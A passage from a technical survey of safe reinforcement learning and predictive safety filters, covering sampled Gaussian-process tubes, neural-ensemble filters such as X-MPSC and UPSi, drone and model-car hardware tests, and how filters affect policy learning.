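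Hashimoto and colleagues test a candidate set with the backward recursion of Abate and colleagues, which at each of N stages needs the expected probability of staying in the set from the next state on. The agent cannot compute this expectation without a model, so the method assumes a *linear Markov decision process*, in which the probability of each outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the state and input, φ₁(x, u), …, φ_d(x, u), with unknown weights. The machine's dynamics need not be linear. Under this assumption, the expectation at every stage is a weighted sum of the same features, so the agent can estimate it by ordinary regression on observed transitions.

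The algorithm then subtracts an allowance for statistical error, which is larger for inputs with few similar data points. If regression predicts a 97% chance of staying inside and the allowance is 4 percentage points, the algorithm uses 93%. A state remains in the set only if the final probability is at least 1 − ε. For continuous states, the algorithm runs the calculation on a grid and adds a further allowance for the gaps between grid points.

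The resulting set can serve as a shield for any learner, because the recursion also identifies which actions are safe in each state. But the proof requires the designer to fix the set before looking at the data and to use independent data for each of the N stages. In the practical version, the agent starts from an initial safe set, searches for a larger one and repeatedly updates the shield using the same growing dataset. Hashimoto and colleagues state that their theorem does not certify this repeated procedure without a further argument. The designer must also know the right features, which is a lot to know about an unknown system.

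Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, turn the usual arrangement around by training the filter itself. A predictive safety filter for a linear system solves a quadratic programme whose constraints have the form

Hy + Wx + b ≥ 0

where y lists the planned inputs and x is the current state. Engineers normally compute H, W and b from the model. Yin and colleagues let reinforcement learning find them. The filter earns reward for leaving proposed inputs unchanged and pays penalties for changing them and for violating constraints. It also gets a bonus for every step it survives, because otherwise it could learn to end an episode early to escape further penalties.

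During training, the filter runs a fixed number of solver iterations, about ten, which makes it fast and lets gradients pass through every iteration. In simulations, it was safer than both a conventional predictive filter and an ordinary neural network. It also intervened less and needed less computation per step.

Because the trained filter is still a quadratic programme, engineers can verify it mathematically. They choose a set of states with flat faces, then solve another optimisation problem to check whether any state in the set, combined with any proposed input, could lead to a next state outside it. If the worst case it finds stays inside, the set is invariant under the filter, and the system remains safe whatever the learner proposes.

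The check uses the matrices A and B of the true dynamics, which training did not use. It also assumes that the dynamics are linear and noise-free, and that the deployed filter runs its solver until it converges rather than stopping after ten iterations. Because the search is non-convex, a solver may miss the worst case, so failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists. An engineer who knows A and B well enough for the check could also have used them to design a conventional filter, but the learned filter needs less computation to run and intervenes less. Without A and B, the only evidence for the learned filter is its test results.

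## 2020 to 2026: tubes from neural networks and sampled models

To rule out dangerous actions in advance, SafeMPC computed tubes from Gaussian processes, which limited the method in two ways.

One problem is the amount of data. Fitting a Gaussian process means inverting a matrix with one row and one column per measurement, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the computation. The starting dataset for a simulated drone discussed below has 65,536 measurements, and storing its matrix would take about 34 gigabytes.

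The other is the width of the tube. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, computed SafeMPC's ellipsoids for a simulated car making an evasive lane change. The manoeuvre took 51 steps of 0.06 seconds, or about three seconds. The ellipsoids grew exponentially. They were extremely wide after 14 steps and too large to compute for longer horizons.

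### Simulating many plausible systems

Much of that width comes from treating the unknown part of the dynamics as if it could change at every step, which was the objection Lew and colleagues raised in 2020. Sampling avoids the problem. A Gaussian process assigns probabilities to whole functions, so a computer can draw complete versions of the model error g that are consistent with the data. A planner then works as follows:

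1. Draw N functions g₁, …, g_N.
2. Simulate a candidate sequence of inputs N times, using one function from start to finish in each simulation.
3. Accept the inputs only if all N trajectories satisfy the constraints and end in the terminal set.

Errors that cancel in reality now cancel in the simulations too. But the true system may still do something that no sample does, as with the sampled tubes of Lew and colleagues. Prajapat and colleagues worked out how many samples are enough when the unknown is a function instead of a few parameters.

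### How many samples are enough

No sample will match g exactly, so they ask for one that differs from g by less than a tolerance ε at every point. The probability that a single draw achieves this is at least

p = e^(−(C + φ(ε)))

The term φ(ε), which depends on the kernel, is defined so that a function drawn from the prior stays within ε of zero everywhere with probability e^(−φ(ε)). The number C limits how complex the gap between g and the model's mean can be, and it can be calculated from the data and the assumed bound on the norm of g.

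All N draws miss with probability at most (1 − p)^N. Setting this to δ/2 gives

N ≥ ln(δ/2) / ln(1 − p)

The other δ/2 covers the chance that C is too small. When δ is 1%, the planner needs about 5,300 samples if one draw in a thousand is close enough, and about 5.3 million if only one in a million is.

As ε shrinks, the required number N grows faster than any fixed power of 1/ε for the squared-exponential kernel, which suits very smooth functions. For Matérn kernels, which allow rougher functions, the bound grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. Both rates increase with the number of inputs to g, so the method suits systems whose unknown part depends on only a few variables.

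The planner then puts a ball around each simulated state to cover the tolerance and the noise. If the noise never exceeds w̄ and the dynamics can stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor L per step, the ball after k steps has radius

(ε + w̄)(1 + L + … + L^(k−1))

multiplied by a constant if g and the noise enter the state with a different scale. These balls still grow exponentially when L exceeds 1, but from a much smaller start. SafeMPC's tube in the earlier one-dimensional example had a radius of 0.37 after five steps, because each step added an error of up to 0.05. With ε = 0.005 and no noise, the ball around each sample has a radius of only 0.037.

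### Discarding samples that the data refute

A controller that replans at every step also needs recursive feasibility. All the simulations restart from the measured state at the next step, and some may then violate the constraints under the old plan. Prajapat and colleagues solve this by discarding samples. Suppose ε and w̄ are both 0.01. A sample within ε of the truth can mispredict the next state by at most 0.02, so the controller discards a sample that predicted 0.50 if the sensors measure 0.56. It applies a similar test to the rest of the predicted trajectory. The trajectories of the remaining samples have changed so little that the old plan, extended by one step in the terminal set, still satisfies the constraints for all of them.

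The close sample always passes, so the system satisfies its constraints for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ if a plan exists at the start. The proof assumes a known bound on the norm of g, a known L, bounded noise, and a terminal set that is invariant, with some margin, for every sampled function.

For the car, Prajapat and colleagues trained the model on 45 noise-free measurements and computed the tube with 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples, each time for a probability of 99%. More samples gave a narrower tube, and with enough samples the tube fitted inside the track for the whole manoeuvre. They had planned the steering with the true dynamics, so this tested only prediction.

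They tested the full controller on a simulated pendulum with a limit on its rotation speed. For ε = 0.002 and a required probability of 99.9%, it needed only 70 samples, which means that roughly one draw in ten was close enough. The pendulum reached the upright position without violating a constraint. However, one solver iteration took about 105 milliseconds with a graphics processor drawing the samples, seven times the pendulum's time step of 15 milliseconds.

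The claim of 99.9% safety depends on the proof, since one successful swing cannot confirm that figure. The proof relies partly on estimates. The researchers estimated φ(ε) by counting how many draws fell close to the mean, and computed the terminal set from 100 sampled functions. In both simulations, the unknown function had only two inputs.

### Pessimism about safety, optimism about information

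Prajapat and colleagues start from a fixed dataset. An agent that gathers its own data must also decide where to explore, and *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that does this by evaluating whole policies. The algorithm learns the dynamics over a series of episodes. After each episode, the set of plausible models contains every function within βσ of the predictions so far. The algorithm uses this set in two opposite ways.

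It uses the worst case for safety, so a policy is acceptable only if its expected total cost stays within a budget d under every plausible model. If d is 1, a policy whose expected cost ranges from 0.3 to 0.8 across the plausible models is acceptable. A policy with a range of 0.1 to 1.4 is rejected, even though it may be the safer of the two, until new data narrow its range to, say, 0.2 to 0.9.

During exploration, the algorithm picks the acceptable policy that could visit the most uncertain states under the most favourable plausible model. It ignores reward in this phase because the highest-reward policy already known to be safe may never gather the data needed to certify a better one. After a set number of episodes, the algorithm switches to maximising reward.

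As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs has an expected cost of at most d. After enough exploration, the agent also finds a policy close to the best one that cautious expansion can reach. The assumptions include at least one policy known to be safe at the start, smooth dynamics with a known bound on their norm, and Gaussian noise.

This is weaker than the whole-run guarantee of Prajapat and colleagues, because it limits only an expected cost. The sufficient number of exploration episodes is also far too large for practical use, because it grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode's length.

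The first experiments used Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart-pole. The agent explored for ten episodes and violated no safety constraints on either system. A version that planned with only the mean prediction did violate them, as did an exploration algorithm with no safety requirement. Pessimism therefore seems to have prevented violations, although the pessimistic agent ended with a lower reward.

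Even here, the program differed from the algorithm in the theorem. Finding the worst of infinitely many plausible models is too hard, so the program simulated a limited number of random trajectories, took the highest cost among them, and added a large penalty to the objective if that cost exceeded the budget. The theorem therefore does not guarantee the zero cost seen in the experiments.

### Networks that disagree where they lack data

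Tasks with camera images produce far too much data for a Gaussian process, so As and colleagues used a *probabilistic ensemble*, a group of neural networks that learn the same dynamics from different random starting weights. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state.

Training pulls the networks' means towards the same value where data are plentiful, but the means usually differ where data are scarce. Their spread therefore serves as a measure of model error, while the variances that the networks predict describe the noise. The time needed to run a trained network does not depend on how much data it was trained on. But the spread has no counterpart to the factor β, which turns a Gaussian process's σ into a proven bound, and it does not reveal errors that all the networks share.

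In the image version of ActSafe, each network compresses the images into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change. The agent replaces the cost c at each step with

c + λ × disagreement

and keeps the discounted sum within the budget. For a large enough λ this would be a pessimistic estimate of the true cost, but As and colleagues set λ by tuning.

The agent also started without a safe policy. It gathered data for 200,000 steps, or 200 episodes, during which nothing enforced safety. This was 4% of all training, and As and colleagues compare it to collecting data under supervision. A real robot would need some other form of protection during those steps.

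After this warm-up, the agent steered a simulated robot to goals, buttons and boxes with a cost limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. It violated the constraint far less than three other safe learning methods, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulator before the researchers changed the motors and the floor friction. Without pessimism and a solver designed to keep each update within the constraint, the agent did not always stay safe after the change.

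A safety requirement did not always slow learning. On a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe needed one million steps of exploration to succeed. The algorithm with no safety requirement failed after one million steps and succeeded after 1.25 million. It probably needed more steps because it spent time on states that a safe policy would never visit.

The safety theorem does not cover any of the image results, because those experiments use a few networks in place of all plausible models, use a tuned penalty in place of the worst case, and give the agent images instead of the state.

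### One tube for each network

An ensemble can also supply the model for a predictive safety filter. *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) gives each network in the ensemble its own tube. The filter, called X-MPSC, accepts a plan only if every tube satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set. It builds the tubes from ellipsoids much as SafeMPC does, using each network's predicted mean and noise, but adds no margin for linearization error.

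The terminal set in X-MPSC grows much as in the probabilistic filter of Wabersich and colleagues, but it is the convex hull of the states from which X-MPSC had found a plan several training rounds earlier. The delay keeps the filter from immediately relying on plans that a faulty model made possible. For nonlinear dynamics, however, this hull may contain unsafe states.

Gronauer and colleagues argue informally that the filter always has a safe plan if a backup controller exists, the terminal set lies within the true safe set, and the true trajectory lies inside or between the tubes. They call it a very strong assumption that the model is accurate, because the networks are reliable only near their training data.

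They tested the filter in simulation on a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-joint arm and a drone. A simple backup controller supplied 8,000 measurements per task, or less than three minutes of data at 50 measurements per second. The filter used five networks with at most 20 neurons per hidden layer, because larger ones made planning too slow.

The filtered learner generally had far fewer violations than five other safe learning methods, although one of them did about as well on the drone. When Gronauer and colleagues added a physics model whose parameters were wrong by 20%, total violations fell about tenfold, with none on the pendulum and nearly none on the drone. The cart remained difficult because its pole starts at an unstable balance point, where it is hard to collect data safely.

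The solver found no plan in up to 2% of steps on most tasks, and in about 39% of steps in the worst case on the arm. When this happened, the filter followed its previous plan. If the solver kept failing for a whole horizon, the filter turned its constraints into penalties, which removes any guarantee. The low violation counts are therefore experimental results, not guaranteed by the method. Even a poor physics model helped a lot, which suggests that the networks alone were often not accurate enough.

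### Measuring where the model can be trusted

A planner that requires all the tubes to be safe can still use regions where the networks' predictions are unreliable. Five tubes can point in different directions and all satisfy the constraints while the real system goes somewhere else. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a filter called UPSi, which uses one tube and keeps it inside a *certain set*, where the networks agree closely.

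For a single state variable, the filter combines the networks' predictions into three numbers:

- s², the estimated variance of the noise, which is the harmonic mean of the predicted variances
- μ, the average of the predicted means, with more weight on networks that predict less noise
- d², the average squared distance of the predicted means from μ.

The measure of certainty is

G = s² / (s² + d²)

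G is 1 when the networks agree perfectly and approaches 0 when they disagree by much more than the noise. With several state variables, matrices replace s² and d², and the filter averages G over the variables. The certain set contains every state and input with G ≥ ξ, for a threshold ξ that the designer chooses.

Suppose two networks both predict noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If their means are 1.02 and 1.08, then d is 0.03 and G is 0.92, which passes a threshold of 0.9. Means of 1.0 and 1.1 give G = 0.8, which fails. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the same means give G = 0.99, so larger model errors can pass the test in noisier systems.

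### The ellipsoid recursion

The tube starts at the measured state with zero size. Let the current ellipsoid have centre z and shape matrix P, let v be the planned input, and let K be a feedback matrix that pulls the real state towards the plan. The next ellipsoid has centre μ(z, v) and shape P′, where

Q = (1 + 1/c₁)FPFᵀ + (1 + c₁)r²S

P′ = (1 + 1/c₂)Q + (1 + c₂)e²I

The matrix F = A + BK describes how deviations from the plan evolve, where A and B are the average slopes of the networks. S is the estimated covariance of the noise, and r limits the size of the noise after scaling by S. The first line maps the old ellipsoid through the linear model and adds the noise. The second adds a ball of radius e to account for what the linear model leaves out. As in SafeMPC, simple formulas give the best values of c₁ and c₂.

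The linearisation correction is

e = ½L_μ(a + b)² + L_S r√(a² + b²)

where a is the largest distance from the centre to a state in the ellipsoid, and b is the largest correction that the feedback makes there. L_μ limits how fast the slopes of the dynamics can change, and L_S does the same for the size of the noise.

A one-dimensional example shows when the correction matters. If A = B = 1, K = −0.5, L_μ = 0.4 and the noise is equally large everywhere, each step changes the tube's radius from ρ to 0.5ρ + 0.45ρ² plus the noise limit.

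| Noise limit | Final radius without correction | Final radius with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | grows without limit |

The correction is almost negligible when the noise is small. With larger noise, a filter that omits the correction can return a tube of modest size even though no finite tube is provably valid.

The filter then solves the usual planning problem with the added constraint that the planned states and inputs stay far enough inside the certain set to keep the whole tube in it.

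UPSi also enlarges its terminal set by adding every tube from a successful plan in the latest episode. This works only if the old plans remain valid under later versions of the model, so Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that the certain set never shrinks and the noise estimates only improve. Retraining a neural network does not ensure either condition, since new data in one region can change its predictions in another.

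### What the theorem covers

The main theorem states that the tube contains every state the real system can reach under the plan. It requires that, inside the certain set,

- the estimated noise is at least as large as the true noise
- the average prediction μ is correct, apart from a negligible error.

The noise must also be bounded, and the designer must know r, L_μ and L_S.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption about μ. The filter can measure whether the networks agree, but the theorem assumes that they are accurate when they do. The tube does not account for the disagreement that the threshold permits. With a single state variable and ξ = 0.9, the root-mean-square difference between the predicted means and μ can be a third of the noise's standard deviation. With ξ = 0.7, it can be about two thirds.

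A correct tube does not by itself ensure that a safe plan will exist at the next step. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that such a plan will exist under further assumptions. One assumption is that the backup controller can keep an entire tube, up to a certain size, inside the terminal set. Another is that the tube computed from the next measured state always fits inside the old one. SafeMPC's ellipsoids could violate a similar requirement.

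The researchers checked the theorem on a simulated cart with a pole, using the true values of the constants and a model trained on 30,000 runs. They simulated the system 100,000 times from one starting state, and the tube contained the resulting reachable sets at every step. This supports the recursion when the model is very accurate, but an agent that has just started to learn does not have such a model.

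### The version that ran in the benchmarks

For the learning experiments, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified the filter in ways that, as they state, break the formal guarantees:

- The tube had no linearisation correction, and the filter added up noise as independent random errors instead of worst cases. If deviations neither grow nor shrink, this makes the tube a third as wide after nine steps.
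- There was no feedback to keep the tube narrow.
- Only the centre of the tube had to stay in the certain set.
- The terminal set was an approximation built from the starting states of successful plans, after the removal of outliers.
- The solver could violate constraints at a high penalty. If it still found no plan, the filter followed the last one, and when that ran out, it applied the learner's action unchanged.

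The settings were also less strict than the theory suggests. Under the model's estimate of the noise, the tube's size corresponded to a probability of 95% for the cart, 70% for the pendulum and only 40% for the drone. The threshold ξ was 0.7 for the cart and 0.9 for the other two.

The tests compared UPSi with X-MPSC on these three systems, with eight training runs for each filter. Both filters protected the same learning algorithm, which also used the ensemble to generate practice data for its policy. The ranges in the table show the lowest and highest values among the eight runs.

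| | Pendulum: UPSi | Pendulum: X-MPSC | Cart: UPSi | Cart: X-MPSC | Drone: UPSi | Drone: X-MPSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps with no plan found | 0.04% | 0.56% | 0.75% | 7.15% | 0.42% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed after training | 11–52% | 0–50% | 46–96% | 0–80% | 81–100% | 0–39% |
| Solving time in training (seconds) | 0.04–0.10 | 0.25–0.96 | 0.27–1.7 | 0.41–9.1 | 10–26 | 4.7–37 |

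UPSi had fewer constraint violations on all three systems, with the clearest improvement on the cart and the drone. Its rewards were about as high as those of the same learner without a filter. UPSi may have been safer because it intervened more often and still found a plan more often, as the table shows. Frequent intervention need not hurt performance, because many of the changes can be small.

These results are good evidence that checking the model's certainty helps, but the reported safety is an experimental result. The simplified tube could have been too narrow at any step without the filter detecting it. The comparison may also favour UPSi somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings for these tasks but ran X-MPSC with its published settings.

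The UPSi filter is also too slow, as yet, to protect a drone in flight. It could update its decision up to 25 times per second on the pendulum, but a single decision took at least 10 seconds on the drone, which has 12 state variables.

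## 2018 to 2026: tests on physical machines and the effect on learning

The predictive filters on a model car and a small real drone had 12.5 to 40 milliseconds for each decision, far less than the filter of Frauenknecht and colleagues needed on a simulated drone. They met that deadline by using much simpler models, based on vehicle physics or a linear fit to flight data.

### A model car and a small drone

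In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues put a filter on a 1:28-scale radio-controlled car driving on a track 80 cm wide. Their model had six state variables and a standard formula for the tyres' sideways force, which matters a great deal in fast corners. Every 12.5 milliseconds, the filter planned 60 steps ahead, or three quarters of a second.

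A plan this short needs a large terminal set. Each plan had to end close to steady driving along the centre line. Tearle and colleagues calculated this steady motion for 21 road curvatures, linearised the dynamics around each, and computed an ellipsoid of states that a single feedback rule keeps invariant in all 21 cases. They then ran 1,000 searches from random starting points for a state in the ellipsoid from which the full nonlinear model would leave it, and found none. The result covers bends of constant curvature, but not the point where one bend meets the next.

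In one test, a person drove the car with a joystick, first sensibly and then deliberately failing to steer round corners or swerving at the wall, and the car stayed on the track. In another test, a neural network learned on the car itself by imitating a predictive racing controller. The filter intervened repeatedly during the first episode, when the network's commands would have cut corners, and made almost no major corrections by the fifth.

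These are demonstrations more than measurements, since Tearle and colleagues don't report the number of runs, the number of violations or a comparison without the filter. Their filter had no tube and treated the track edge as a soft constraint, so the theory didn't rule out a violation. *Chronos and CRS* (2022) later included the same kind of filter in a platform for miniature cars.

In *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023) flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor. The drone's task was to swing 1.5 m to either side, but the constraints allowed only 0.75 m. The filter's model had two state variables, position and speed along a line, because the drone's own controller handled everything else. The task controller was a fixed linear rule with no learning. Without the filter, the drone broke both the position and speed limits. With it,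 the drone turned back well before the position limit, partly because the measured model error was large and the margins had to cover it.

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained policies in simulation and then flew them on the same type of drone, along a figure of eight that was also too large for the constraints. The largest model error they measured was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the error bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. The largest error was therefore more than twice the bound, so the worst-case guarantee did not cover these flights.

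| | Car, 2021 | Drone, 2023 | Drone, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the model | Vehicle physics with tyre forces | Linear fit to flight data | Linear fit to flight data |
| Time available per decision | 12.5 ms | 40 ms | 40 ms |
| Runs | No count given | 5 per filter | 5 per policy |
| Violations without the filter | No comparison | Position and speed | No figures for flight |
| Violations with the filter | None in the lap with a human driver | None reported | No figures for flight |

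Early quadrotor tests of reachability-based filters needed a grid. Researchers have since used neural approximations of the value function to build such filters for walking robots, robot arms and fast race cars, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

### What five safe flights can show

Suppose each run fails independently with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

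(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It is too rough for five runs, where the exact bound is 45%, so a drone that completes five flights without a violation could still fail on nearly half its flights. The 2023 study flew five versions of the filter five times each. If none of those 25 flights had a violation and all five versions had the same failure rate, the bound would be 11%. Getting below 0.1% would be tedious but possible, since the 3,000 flights needed would take 17 hours in the air at 20 seconds each.

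Time steps within a flight are far from independent, because a drone that is well inside its limits at one step is almost certain to be inside them at the next. The 3/n formula therefore can't be reliably applied to the 2,485 steps in five flights of 497 steps, where it would give 0.12%.

The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trial. Every flight in the 2023 study started from the same point and followed the same path. The joystick test covered harder conditions, since the driver was trying to crash. Hardware trials can test the assumptions of a proof, such as whether the solver finishes in time and whether the model error stays within its assumed limit. No number of safe runs can prove a worst-case guarantee, but a single violation would show that at least one of its assumptions was false.

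### Which action to record

A learner that trains behind a filter can store either the action it proposed or the action the filter applied. If it stores the proposed action, the filter becomes part of the environment, and the data might include a proposal of +0.3 that moved the system by only 0.2. Storing the applied action instead gives data that describe the machine alone.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that which action to record depends on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm learns only from the actions of its current policy, so it has to record the action that policy proposed. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions from any source, so it can also treat the filter as an expert and record the corrected action.

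Learning from the applied action can lead to a poor policy, even though it seems to be the more accurate record. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) analyses this for Q-learning, which estimates the future cost Q(x, u) of applying input u in state x and chooses the input with the lowest estimate. If that input is unsafe, the filter projects it onto the safe set, applying the closest safe input, which may not be the safe input with the lowest cost.

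Take a robot with a left and a right wheel, whose speeds are u₁ and u₂, and let

Q = 10(u₁ − u₂)² + (u₁ + u₂ − 4)²

Suppose a robot should drive straight with both wheels at speed 2, but its left motor is hot and must not exceed 1. Projection picks the closest safe input, (1, 2), which makes the robot swerve and gives a Q value of 11, where lower is better. Slowing the right wheel to 1.18 as well reduces Q to 3.6. Gros and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the safe input with the lowest Q, without a separate projection.

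Policy gradient methods need a different correction. For a deterministic policy π with parameters θ, the right gradient of the total cost J is

∇J = E[ ∇π(x) · M · ∇A(x, u) ]

where u is the applied input and the advantage A is the extra cost of u compared with what the policy would normally incur. The matrix M describes how the applied input responds to small changes in the proposed one. In the robot example M keeps changes to the right wheel and deletes changes to the left one, which is already at its limit. An algorithm that leaves out M gets a biased gradient.

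For a random policy the correction is simpler still:

∇J = E[ ∇log π(u_L | x) · A(x, u) ]

The gradient uses the probability of the proposed input u_L and the advantage of the applied input u. This works as long as the filter does not depend on θ. With these corrections the gradient is unbiased, so learning can reach at least a locally optimal policy. Gros and colleagues tested only the random version, on one simulated system with two state variables.

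Oh and colleagues prove a stronger result for a learner that records the actions it proposes. They assume a *perfect filter*, which passes every action that keeps the state in the largest possible safe set and replaces every other action with a safe one. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary problems with discounted, bounded rewards then also converges with the filter, and its best policy with the filter achieves as much reward as the best safe policy without it.

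The best achievable reward with the filter is the same as the best that a safe policy can achieve without it. A safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter never changes them and the policy gets the same reward either way. Conversely, any learner combined with the filter is itself a safe policy, so it can't do better than the best safe policy. This doesn't contradict the robot example, because a learner that records its proposals can find out that proposing (1, 1.18) gets more reward than proposing (2, 2). The same is true of the agent on the integer line in Koller and colleagues' example.

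Real predictive filters are imperfect because their tubes and short horizons exclude some safe actions, so the learner can do no better than the best policy the filter permits. The theorem also assumes a fixed filter whose response depends only on the current state and the proposed action. The probabilistic filter of Wabersich and colleagues does not meet these conditions, because its response also depends on the planned state carried over from the previous step, and its terminal set can grow.

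### Many proposals, one action

A filter can make the best action harder to find even when it still allows that action. Suppose a filter reduces every proposal above +0.2 to +0.2, and the best action is +0.1. Proposals of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4 all earn the same reward, so a learner proposing 0.3 has no evidence that it should go lower. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing.

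Training can treat the filter as part of the environment or as the last layer of the policy. The second approach uses the matrix M to differentiate through the filter. Both approaches have the same optimum, and for stochastic policies trained with estimates of the value of each state, their updates are also identical.

The two designs differ for deterministic policies. With the filter in the environment, the learner follows the slope of a network that predicts future reward. A perfect prediction would be flat above +0.2, but a real network smooths the corner and usually leaves some slope. Differentiating through the filter gives a slope of exactly zero in the blocked direction, however accurate the network is. In simulations of a pendulum, a quadrotor, a building's energy system and a navigation task, several of the runs that differentiated through the filter failed to converge. None failed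 with the filter in the environment.

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for being corrected, w‖u_L − u‖². With w = 1, the penalty is 0.04 for a proposal of 0.4 and 0.01 for a proposal of 0.3, so training favours the lower proposal. Markgraf and colleagues found that adding this term directly to the policy's training objective brings the proposal only to the edge of the safe set, while training a second network to predict all future penalties can move it inside. With the better of these two remedies, differentiating through the filter did at least as well as the penalised alternative on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time.

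The weight w needs careful tuning. On the pendulum, a large weight made the environment version perform much worse. In the navigation task, where the shortest route passes close to obstacles, penalties slightly reduced the reward of the random policies.

### Training with the filter or adding it afterwards

In 2024, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the difference directly on a simulated drone with 12 state variables, training each version five times and evaluating it from 100 starting states. The filtered versions combined three changes: the filter corrected every training action, the learner received a penalty for corrections, and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan. The highest possible return was 250.

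| Training | Return with filter | Return after removing filter | Training steps in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| No filter, penalty 0.1 for violations | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Filter, correction penalty 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, correction penalty 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |

Adding a filter after training reduced the unpenalised policy's return by about 10%. Training with the filter recovered almost two thirds of that loss. With the filter active in both cases, the policy trained with it achieved a return less than 2% higher than the best policy trained without it, while returns varied by about 14 points between runs and starting states. The few remaining violations came from soft constraints in the filter.

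The filter made a bigger difference to learning speed. The fastest filtered version reached 80% of its final return in about a seventh of the time the fastest unfiltered one needed, and passed a return of 200 with 1.8 times fewer training steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so the filter may not save any time overall in a fast simulator. In a slower and more realistic simulator, the overhead was only about 13%, and on a physical machine the number of steps matters far more.

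A policy can also come to depend on its filter. A drone policy trained with a small penalty for filter corrections was nearly useless without the filter. Training with a penalty of 10 restored its return, but the policy still violated constraints without the filter and so continued to need it.

On the real drone, with the filter active in every flight, the policy trained without the filter or a penalty scored 263.5 out of 375. Training with the filter raised the score to 316.1. Training with only a plain penalty for violations raised it to 311.7, so most of the improvement came from discouraging violations in any form.

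Oh and colleagues found a similar pattern with a simulated car, over five training runs per method. Their filter, a predictive shield whose learned backup policy brings the car to a stop, allowed no violations. On a task that rewarded fast driving near a wall, the filtered learner improved faster and ended with a higher reward than the unfiltered one. On a task with few hazards along the way, the two learners performed about equally. The filter seems to help most where an unfiltered learner would spend much of its time crashing.

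Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, fine-tuned a policy on a real air hockey robot without correcting the learner's actions. They rewrite each constraint k(x) ≤ 0 as k(x) + μ = 0, where μ ≥ 0 measures how far the state is from violating the constraint. The allowed pairs of x and μ form a surface, and the learner's action only picks a direction along it. Every action is therefore permitted, and no optimiser runs between the learner and the robot. The designer must know the dynamics and supply constraints that already account for the future, whereas a predictive filter accounts for it by planning ahead.

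### Chattering

When a controller repeatedly pushes a machine towards a limit and a filter repeatedly pushes it back, the result can be a rapid oscillation called *chattering*. The standard filter minimises only the correction at the current step. It lets the machine run almost up to the limit, corrects it sharply, and then allows the controller's next push towards the limit because that push is safe again. The fast switching wastes effort and can undermine the safety guarantee, because engineers usually fit the model to smoother motion and its error during rapid switching may exceed the bound that the guarantee assumes.

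In their 2023 study Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues changed the filter's objective to cover the next M steps:

minimise Σ w(j)·‖π(x_j) − v_j‖², for j = 0, …, M − 1

Here v_j is the planned input j steps from now, π(x_j) is the input the controller would propose at that step in a simulation with the filter's own model, and the weights w(j) = 0.85ʲ make later corrections count less. The constraints are unchanged, so the proof of recursive feasibility still holds. Setting M = 1 gives the standard filter.

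On the real drone, the standard filter let the position oscillate near the limit by 16.3 cm on average. The new filter with M = 10 reduced this to 3.6 cm. It intervened more often, at 194 of 497 steps instead of 76, but its largest corrections were about a third smaller. In simulation, it took 60% longer to solve.

Tearle and colleagues had instead penalised changes in the input along the whole plan. On the drone, this roughly halved the rate of input change compared with the standard filter, while the ten-step filter cut it by 80%. In simulation, the input penalty also interfered unnecessarily, altering a fast but safe motion that the other filters left unchanged.

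Looking several steps ahead requires a controller that the filter can simulate, so it can't be used with a human driver. It also makes the filter change whenever the policy does, so neither the simple correction of Gros and colleagues nor the theorem of Oh and colleagues applies during training. In the 2024 study, the filter looked one step ahead during training and two afterwards. On the real drone, training with a correction penalty of 10 reduced the rate of input change to 154, from 237 with neither filter nor penalty. Training with the plain penalty for violations gave even smoother flight, at 144.

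## 2018 to 2026: how the guarantees fail when their assumptions do

In the 2024 drone flights, the model error exceeded the filter's bound, and this was visible in the data. But other assumptions can be wrong without any sign until the system fails.

### How small risks add up

The simulated car of Wabersich and colleagues had a 98% tube and drove episodes of 60 steps. If a filter uses its full allowance, the expected number of violating steps is 60 × 0.02 = 1.2 per episode. The chance of at least one violation depends on how the violations are related:

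- If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70%.
- If a single cause, such as a badly wrong model, produces a violation at every step or at none, it is 2%.
- If the violations are spread as evenly as possible over the episodes, it is 100%.

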